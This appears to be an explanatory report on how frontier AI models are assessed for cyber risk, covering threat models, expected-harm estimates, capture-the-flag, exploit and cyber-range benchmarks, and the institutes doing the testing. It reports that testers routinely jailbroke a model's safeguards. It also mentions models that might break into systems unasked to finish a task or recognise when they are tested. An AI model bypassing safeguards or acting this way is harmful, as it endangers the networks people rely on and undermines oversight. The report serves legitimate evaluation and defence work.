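# Cyber risk assessment of frontier AI models: methods, scope and who should conduct them

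## What a cyber risk assessment of an AI model is, and who carries one out

A cyber risk assessment of an AI model is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm to computer systems would be if the model went into use. It covers harm people do with the model's help, such as breaking into a company's network, and harm the model does by itself while working on something else. Assessors concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that writes and corrects software well also tends to be good at finding flaws in it, even though developers do not build frontier models primarily as hacking tools. Developers, government bodies and private evaluators all carry out assessments. Much of the work takes place before release, and the developer usually reports part of it in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

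In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether to release Claude Mythos Preview, to whom, and with what limits. It had described the model as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity. Gold reported for CNN a month later, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the company kept the model from the general public, gave access to a select group of approved organisations and briefed senior US officials on its abilities. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" could not have settled those terms. Such a decision depends on at least five separate questions, and an assessor can answer some of them well and others badly.

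### Five questions behind a release decision

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions, regardless of what it would do in ordinary use. In 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The American institute, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the model 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, one challenge fewer than the best of the other models in the comparison, which solved 35%, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 unpublished ones of its own. At the "apprentice" level, the model solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model. NIST warned that small differences like these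 may fall within the margin of error.

A score does not measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available, such as search engines, published attack code and older AI models. The 2024 challenges did not measure it either. Both institutes compared Claude with other AI models, which shows whether the newest model is better than its rivals but not whether any of them helps a criminal do more than he could without one. Uplift also depends on the attacker. A model may let an intelligence service work faster, and it may give a beginner an ability he did not have. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) cited relatively unsophisticated criminals who were making money from AI-generated ransomware, but he also called it an open question which groups of attackers will benefit most. Meserole speaks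 from inside the industry, as head of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers support.

A cyber risk assessment may also consider a model's propensity, which is how often it takes harmful actions that nobody requested. For example, a model given an ordinary assignment might break into a locked system because that is the shortest way to finish. Capability scores don't reliably predict propensity, since a highly skilled model may rarely take such actions and a mediocre one may take them often. Propensity had little practical importance while models could barely hack. By November 2026, several companies had disclosed their own models' involvement in cyberattacks, and *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) described growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents.

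Developers use several safeguards against misuse of a model. They train it to refuse harmful requests, run detectors that look for misuse, limit who gets access and monitor accounts. Assessors test what these safeguards stop, partly by red teaming, which means playing the attacker. In particular, they try jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Both institutes did this to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The American team used public jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases; the British team added jailbreaks of its own and got past them routinely. For capability tests, developers often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

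Finally, an assessment estimates the harm that remains once all of this is taken together, which no single test can measure. NIST wrote of the Claude jailbreaks that such results cannot by themselves determine a model's risks, since a developer may have other measures in place. The significance of a jailbreak also depends on the model's capabilities. In 2024 the model's refusals were easy to bypass, but it solved only about a third of a set of public puzzles. The same jailbreak result would be alarming for a model that could break into a defended network on its own. The remaining harm also depends on the targets. Meserole expects the largest effect on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences and which skilled attackers used to consider not worth the effort.

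### How an attack works

Suppose the staff of a rural hospital log in from home through a remote-access server, and the server's software has a flaw that makes it run any commands contained in an unusually long request. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code, or the exact series of inputs, that uses the flaw to gain access. Someone who finds a vulnerability doesn't necessarily have an exploit. Many flaws only crash a program, and an expert can take a long time to get from a crash to control of the machine.

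A patch is the manufacturer's fix for a vulnerability. A vulnerability the manufacturer does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. Even a careful organisation then has no patch to install. Once released, a patch protects only the machines that have installed it. It can even help attackers for a while, because comparing a program's old and new versions often reveals where the flaw was. An organisation that takes a month to install its updates is exposed for that month to a flaw that anyone can study.

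The hospital's server may hold no valuable data, but an intruder who controls it will search it for credentials, which are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that computers use to identify their users. With an administrator's password, he can log in to the billing system, the backups and the patient records as if he were a member of staff. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Finally, he copies the records out (exfiltration), or encrypts them and demands money for the key (ransomware). Many attacks need no exploit and begin with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page.

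Security specialists divide such a sequence in several ways. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, introduced the "cyber kill chain" in 2011. It has seven stages: reconnaissance of the target, preparation of the malicious code, delivery, exploitation, installation of lasting access, command and control (steering the captured machine from outside), and carrying out the attacker's goal. The name, which comes from the military, reflects the idea that a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one link. MITRE ATT&CK, a free catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is much more detailed and does not assume a fixed order. It lists techniques that real attackers have used and sorts them by purpose, such as gaining credentials or avoiding detection.

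These schemes let an assessor state which stages of an attack a model helps with. A model that writes convincing fake emails but can't navigate a network helps with delivery and leaves the attacker to do the rest. A more capable model could carry out every stage and move from each to the next without a person. According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used AI in reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration, but this does not establish that any one model did all four in a single attack.

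Much of the recent concern is about AI agents. An agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs in a loop. The model receives a goal, issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. An agent can therefore scan a network itself instead of explaining to a person how to do it, as a chatbot would. In the institutes' 2024 agent tasks, the model repeated this loop in a virtual environment until it succeeded or reached a step limit. The software around the model affects how well it performs. OpenAI's o1 model, which the two institutes tested next, had trouble calling its tools, so the testers adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* acknowledges that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher.

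Defenders use nearly all of these skills too. They must find a vulnerability before they can repair it, and they search for it much as a criminal would. A working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw needs urgent repair. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their own networks for the same reason. Meserole gives two examples involving AI. In 2024, a team in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used an AI agent to find and patch a flaw in SQLite, which is very common database software. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source code.

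Once a vulnerability is found, defenders have to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that has not received it. A model that speeds up discovery for both sides may therefore shift the balance between them, and an assessor cannot tell from a high score for finding vulnerabilities which side will gain. Safeguards are also hard to design, because a model that refuses all work on exploits is less useful to the people who protect hospitals. Developers have responded partly by restricting access by user rather than by subject. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both give advanced capabilities to trusted security practitioners so that they can find and fix flaws sooner.

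### Who carries out assessments

Developers do most of the testing. They have the model before anyone else, can examine it during training, and decide whether to release it. They also have a commercial interest in that decision.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. According to the institute, its tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, and it has worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In 2026 CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older name because it appears on most of the relevant work. CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations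 of capabilities that may threaten national security, including in cybersecurity, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, handles classified work. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NSA specialists and staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, had earlier helped the American institute with the cyber tests of o1. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act and is the only regulator among these government bodies.

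Private evaluators work mostly by agreement with developers. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists it, along with the two government institutes, as an outside assessor of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' offensive cyber abilities for their developers.

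### A short chronology

On 1 November 2023, during the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American institute to evaluate frontier models (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, Reuters). Britain launched its own institute the next day by making an existing taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

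The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their Claude 3.5 Sonnet results in November 2024. This was the first time they had shared results from parallel tests of a model before deployment (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024). Their o1 results followed in December.

In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the change to a focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute became CAISI that June, with much the same role.

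Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In late September he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). By 12 October news agencies were referring to CAISI as CAISSI, the American centre's third name in three years.

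## From capability to risk through threat models and estimates of harm

Unlike a model's capability, its uplift depends on the attacker using it, and neither is an estimate of harm. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm that the release adds to what would have happened anyway. Total risk is all the expected harm from cyberattacks once the model is available, including attacks that criminals would have carried out without it. Marginal risk can therefore be small even when total risk is very high.

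Any figure for marginal risk depends on the baseline against which a model is compared. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a shared baseline is necessary but often hard to establish. Developers usually compare a new model with AI models that are already available. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that this treats growing danger as acceptable progress, because the baseline rises with every release. In a hypothetical case where each of seven releases adds 10% to the harm that was possible before it, each increase looks small, but together they nearly double the harm. Comparing a model with a world without AI avoids this problem, but developers learn little from it about what withholding one model would achieve.

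AI can add to harm along two pathways, which call for different tests. On the uplift pathway, the model helps a person attack, for example by writing code the person could not write. On the autonomy pathway, the model carries out the whole attack, even if a person chose the target. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that its member companies' safety policies have converged on these two possibilities. The supply of skilled people and the hours they can work limit attacks on the uplift pathway, while autonomous systems could run day and night against many targets at once. Real cases do not always fit one pathway. In a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and people kept a small directing role.

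### Building a threat model

A threat model is an account of who attacks what, by which steps, and where the AI model helps. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies start with the most severe outcomes and work backwards. To find these outcomes, companies can look at past incidents, such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, or hold a workshop with AI researchers and security specialists. They then describe one concrete attack in detail.

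The rural hospital with the flawed remote-access server can serve as an example, with invented details. The actor is a ransomware gang of ten people with about $1 million to spend. Its target is one small hospital where nobody watches the network at night. The attack has six stages: the gang finds the server, exploits the flaw, steals an administrator's password, reaches the backups, copies the patient records and encrypts everything.

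Next, the assessor looks for the bottleneck, the step that stops this gang today. If someone has already published an exploit for the flaw, a model that writes exploits adds little. If the gang instead lacks someone who can move through an unfamiliar network without setting off alarms, a model that is mediocre at exploits but good at navigating networks is more dangerous to this hospital than one that is good only at exploits.

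The assessor also has to write down the assumptions. In this example, they might include that the gang can get past the model's refusals, that the hospital takes a month to install patches, and that its backups are connected to the main network. The assumption about backups matters a lot because a hospital with offline backups can restore its systems without paying for a key, although the gang could still threaten to publish the records.

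Once assessors have identified the bottleneck, they can choose tests that bear on it. The Frontier Model Forum lists five tasks worth testing because they tend to hold attackers back: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. For each task, a company should assess whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. Threat models also need regular revision because attackers keep finding unanticipated uses for AI.

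Assessors often describe the attacker only vaguely. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Specifying these in advance, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial, would make it harder for a company to switch to a less capable attacker after seeing a worrying result. Company policies mostly concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled and well-funded groups, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges may be able to do the greatest harm. The Forum does not settle how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group planning a very large attack.

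### Expected yearly harm

A simple formula puts both kinds of help on the same scale:

**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success**

In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to attack small hospitals, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a yearly total of 20 successful attacks and $10 million of harm. A new model then lets more gangs take part and makes each of them more effective. If the hospitals' software suppliers also use the model to find and repair flaws, the attackers' success rate falls back to 2%.

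| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $10m |
| Attackers use the model | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | $30m |
| Attackers and defenders use it | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | $15m |

The model is the same in the second and third cases and would get the same score on any capability test, but its marginal risk is $20 million in one and $5 million in the other. The difference comes entirely from what the defenders do and how quickly they do it. If the repairs take six months to reach the hospitals, the first year costs $22.5 million.

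Because expected harm is an average, it can be the same for very different situations. The first row could describe 20 hospitals losing $500,000 each. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 billion has the same expected value, but a government would prepare for it differently.

### Nine models of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put real estimates into a version of this formula. The group, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack:

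- an amateur who uses phishing to divert invoice payments
- a small group that buys stolen passwords, copies data and extorts its owner
- a small group that steals passwords and sells them to other criminals
- a crime syndicate that floods websites with traffic and may demand a ransom
- a ransomware gang that attacks a small company
- a similar gang that attacks a large company
- a state-level team that sabotages a regional power utility
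- a state-level team that sabotages a much larger utility
- a leading state's top cyber unit that steals weapons designs

The researchers split "attempts" into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They also split the chance of success into steps, using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. In their models an attacker has to succeed at every included step, so the chances multiply:

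**P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)**

An attack that needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. Making one step certain doubles that to about 6%. Raising all five steps to 60% gives nearly 8%, so modest help with every step can matter more than complete mastery of one. If either of two independent techniques is enough, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Techniques that work 40% and 50% of the time therefore give the attacker a 70% chance of success.

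For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline of yearly harm if AI gave attackers no useful help. They used incident data from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and one specialist reviewed each baseline. "Marginal risk" in this study therefore means risk compared with no AI at all, a much lower starting point than developers generally use.

The researchers then had to link AI test scores to the numbers in the formula. They took the scores from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. No data connect either benchmark to actual attacks, so the researchers relied on expert judgement. An expert looks at a benchmark task,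 imagines an AI model that can solve it and everything easier, and then estimates, for example, how often a ransomware gang with that model would get through a particular step.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to do this for the scenario of ransomware against a small company. That scenario alone required each expert to estimate ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty, or 50 estimates in total. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

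The team had far too little expert time to repeat this for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced those estimates while playing five invented specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The researchers then turned every estimate into a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range of possible yearly losses. Each repetition draws all its values from one expert's distributions, so that a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

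The simulation compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best results as of October 2025, which were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

With AI at the 2025 level, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. The amateur phisher gained most from 2025 models, but Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The increase in harm came from more attackers, more attempts per attacker, a higher chance of success and larger losses. The contribution of each factor differed greatly between scenarios, though attempts per attacker never contributed most. The team found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move on to larger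 and better-defended victims, and the results for attacks on power utilities were mixed.

Several of these results are weaker than they look. The largest gain at the 2025 level appeared in the phishing scenario, although neither benchmark tests social engineering. Claude's rationale cited the known ability of AI models to write personalised emails, so the benchmark scores probably had little effect on the figure. Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's rationale was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that Claude's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the average, so part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

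The one scenario that both humans and Claude estimated gives some idea of the uncertainty. Claude's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger for the humans than for Claude. The humans also disagreed widely among themselves, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. A minority of very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline figure, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

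The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. In the hospital example, this means calculating the $30 million case but not the $15 million one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage.

### Adding defenders and new evidence with Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a broader kind of Bayesian network to estimate how likely it is that an AI model crosses a given limit on acceptable risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts influence which. Each node carries probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. SaferAI's risk models are simple Bayesian networks too, but they only calculate forwards, from a test score to a loss. The Berkeley group's networks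 would also include defences, and analysts would update them as evidence comes in.

A network with two nodes shows how this works, again with invented numbers. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a criminal's phishing email is as good as an expert's. Expert-quality emails fool 50% of recipients and ordinary ones fool 12%. The chance that a recipient falls for the email is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 23%. If a new test shows that a widely available model writes expert-quality emails, and the analysts raise the 30% to 80%, this chance rises to about 42%. Analysts can also reason backwards from the outcome. If someone has fallen for an email under the original assumptions, the chance that it was expert-quality rises from 30% to 64%.

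Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study because there is a lot of evidence about it. They break AI's effect into realistic content, personal targeting, automation and volume, and match each to possible data. For instance, an industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Attacks might have multiplied for reasons unrelated to AI, so the network needs other evidence as well.

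The approach has practical limits. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply many of them. Standard networks cannot contain loops, so they are poor at modelling a contest in which attackers adopt AI, defenders respond and attackers change their methods again. Nobody can check the result against a record of past catastrophes either. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted a known AI-assisted campaign.

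### The dispute over false precision

All this work is a response to dissatisfaction with assessments that stop at capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and was written partly by researchers from the SaferAI and Berkeley projects. It argues that a benchmark shows at most that a capability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it, how much damage would follow, or whether a given safeguard is sufficient. One score may also mix several abilities. Testing skills separately misses how attackers' motives and methods combine with targets' defences, which can make an assessment either too alarming or too reassuring.

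Workshop participants also criticised the benchmarks. AI models score so high on some that the results no longer distinguish between them, companies could tune models to do well, and models may recognise that they are being tested. These objections are fair, but many also apply to the risk models, since SaferAI's risk models use benchmark scores as input.

There is therefore a strong case for calling the resulting figures false precision. In eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, a language model supplied the estimates of AI's effect, and where humans did the same work, the answer could differ tenfold. A figure in dollars sounds like a measurement, and people will repeat it without its range. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues adds that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.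 Uplift will also become harder to estimate as criminals use AI for more of their work, because investigators will have fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Estimates may come to depend on trials with recruited participants.

Supporters reply that the alternative also consists of guesses, which are left unstated. A company that says a model's help to attackers is not "significant" has judged likelihood and damage without showing that judgement to anyone. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can use published numbers to find exactly where they disagree. In the hospital example, a critic could accept the 1,500 attempts but dispute the 4%, and both sides would know what evidence to look for. Supporters also point to nuclear power, where a large American study in 1975 estimated the probability of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures, and where the methods improved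 over decades. The comparison is limited because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts may fail, whereas criminals actively look for ways around defences.

The reply is a better reason to publish the structure and assumptions than to trust the total. Murray and colleagues take a similar view and suggest using their results for comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Even these comparisons need care, because Claude's estimates were close to the human ones for chances of success but far lower for quantities. They therefore probably understate how much of the added harm comes from an increase in the number of attackers.

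### National threat assessments

Governments also publish forecasts about AI and cyberattacks. These cover what criminals and hostile states are likely to do over the next few years with all the tools they have, but do not include estimates of what any single model adds to the threat.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In May 2025 it extended its forecast to 2027. It expected AI to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, but considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" to mean a probability of roughly 95% or more, and "unlikely" to mean roughly 25–35%. Company policies that refer to "meaningful" uplift have no such scale.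 The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was consistent with the forecast because people were still directing it, but it came close to what the centre had considered unlikely. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning that is also an assessment of this kind.

Even a correct national forecast of cyberattacks can be of little help to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Attacks may increase because of models that are already public, in which case withholding a new one would change little. The forecast is more useful to a hospital, which has to prepare for attacks regardless of which model the attackers use. Assessors of individual models can also use it as evidence of how many attacks to expect without the new model.

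## Measuring offensive capability with tasks, exploits and simulated networks

Once assessors have a threat model, they test which steps of the attack an AI model can carry out. The five main types of test are written questions, hacking puzzles, reproduction of known vulnerabilities, development of working exploits, and attacks on simulated networks. The simpler tests measure one skill at a time and are easy to score. Realistic tests combine many skills, so they give better evidence of whether an AI model could carry out the attack in the threat model, but it is harder to tell why the AI model failed.

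### Questions and puzzles

A question set tests what a model knows about security. The model answers hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute described this as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. The method measures little beyond knowledge, since a model may explain a type of vulnerability correctly and still fail to find it in real software.

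A capture-the-flag task gives the model tools and access to a small target, such as a single program or website with a deliberate weakness. The target contains a string of text, the flag, which the model can reach only by exploiting the weakness. The model passes if it submits the right string, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. Each task isolates a skill such as cryptography, web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

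UK AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks of this kind, sorted into four levels by the experience people typically need to solve them. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Of the 70, 18 are at the level of people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 are for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts with more than ten. A model usually gets five attempts at each task, and its score is the average success rate.

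No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and it scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The technology news site The Decoder noted that this 2.8-point gap was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's own score fell by more than that between the two reports, by 4.4 points.

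Puzzles also stop being informative once models solve all of them. By February 2026 every leading model could solve all of UK AISI's basic-level puzzles, so evaluators keep writing harder sets. The security company Irregular bases its FrontierCyber challenges on real systems and groups them by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work done with OpenAI, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of them, so the set can still distinguish between better models.

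### From a known flaw to a working exploit

A weakness planted in a small program may not resemble the flaws in large, old and complicated software. Other benchmarks therefore use vulnerabilities that people have found in real programs. CyberGym has 1,507 such vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and it passes if it produces an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. BountyBench, which SaferAI used in its risk models, gives separate results for detecting, exploiting and repairing a flaw, so assessors can use the result for the step that most limits an attacker.

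CyberGym measures a model's progress only as far as a crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the route from a known flaw to control of a machine into 16 milestones and records how many a model reaches. The benchmark contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is hard enough to exploit that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in the set, even though all the flaws are publicly known.

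The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It can take up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. It can submit any number of attempts for grading, and a program checks each one against fresh random values. An attempt counts only if it succeeds in all three rounds of a check, so a lucky guess or a memorised value does not pass. Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on each flaw and counted the best progress across the three runs.

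The 16 milestones fall into five groups, from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's own code. In between, the model has to break out of a sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to V8's own part of the computer's memory. For each group, the table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached at least one milestone. The last column counts only the final milestone.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained access beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
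|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview would have looked moderately better than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark that counted only crashes, but its lead in full exploits is far larger. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when the researchers replaced their own software with OpenAI's coding tool. Counting only the best of three runs makes the models look somewhat more reliable than they are. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three. Its runs cost $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

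ExploitBench measures well the danger of attacks on people who have not yet installed an available patch. It does not test whether a model can find an unknown flaw, because the patch shows where to look. It also covers only one piece of software. ExploitGym, another benchmark from 2026, has 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, but it records only success or failure. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that ExploitGym's scoring is better for measuring what share of flaws a model can exploit by any route.

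### The Last Ones, from start to score

An intruder with a working exploit has to decide where to use it, what to look for next and what to do when a route is blocked. Some tests, such as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, cover part of this with multi-step scenarios. They test whether a model chooses well between branches, keeps to its constraints and recovers when the situation differs from what it expected. A cyber range goes further and simulates a whole network.

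UK AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones". It represents a company's network, with about 20 computers in four separate sections. Experts built a route through it with 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

At the start of a run, the AI agent controls a computer with standard security tools and a connection to the company's network, but it has no passwords. It must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The software around the model runs a simple agent loop and condenses the record of the agent's work when it becomes too long for the model to process at once.

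The agent first has to learn what is on the network and get into one of the machines. It then has to steal credentials, move to other machines, figure out how unfamiliar programs work and gain further access. The steps depend on one another, so an agent that misses a password in one place may be unable to enter the next section. The run ends when the agent has the data or has used 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

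A run's score is the number of steps it completes, and only a run that completes all 32 counts as solving the range. UK AISI usually makes ten attempts per model, then reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end. The steps differ in difficulty, so a model that averages 16 has not necessarily done half the work.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Those three runs account for most of its lead. They contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so the other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore did better mainly because in some runs it got past the point where earlier models had stopped and could then reach the end, not because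 it was uniformly better at every stage.

UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, although AISI had first reported 2 of 10.

UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell from the number of steps completed alone whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office systems that an attacker has to pass through first, so its failure also did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first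 model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range has defenders who respond to an attack, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access, but that its ability against well-defended ones remained uncertain. AISI has since built Zero Energy, a better-defended range with no planted route, and describes it in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

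### How much ten attempts can establish

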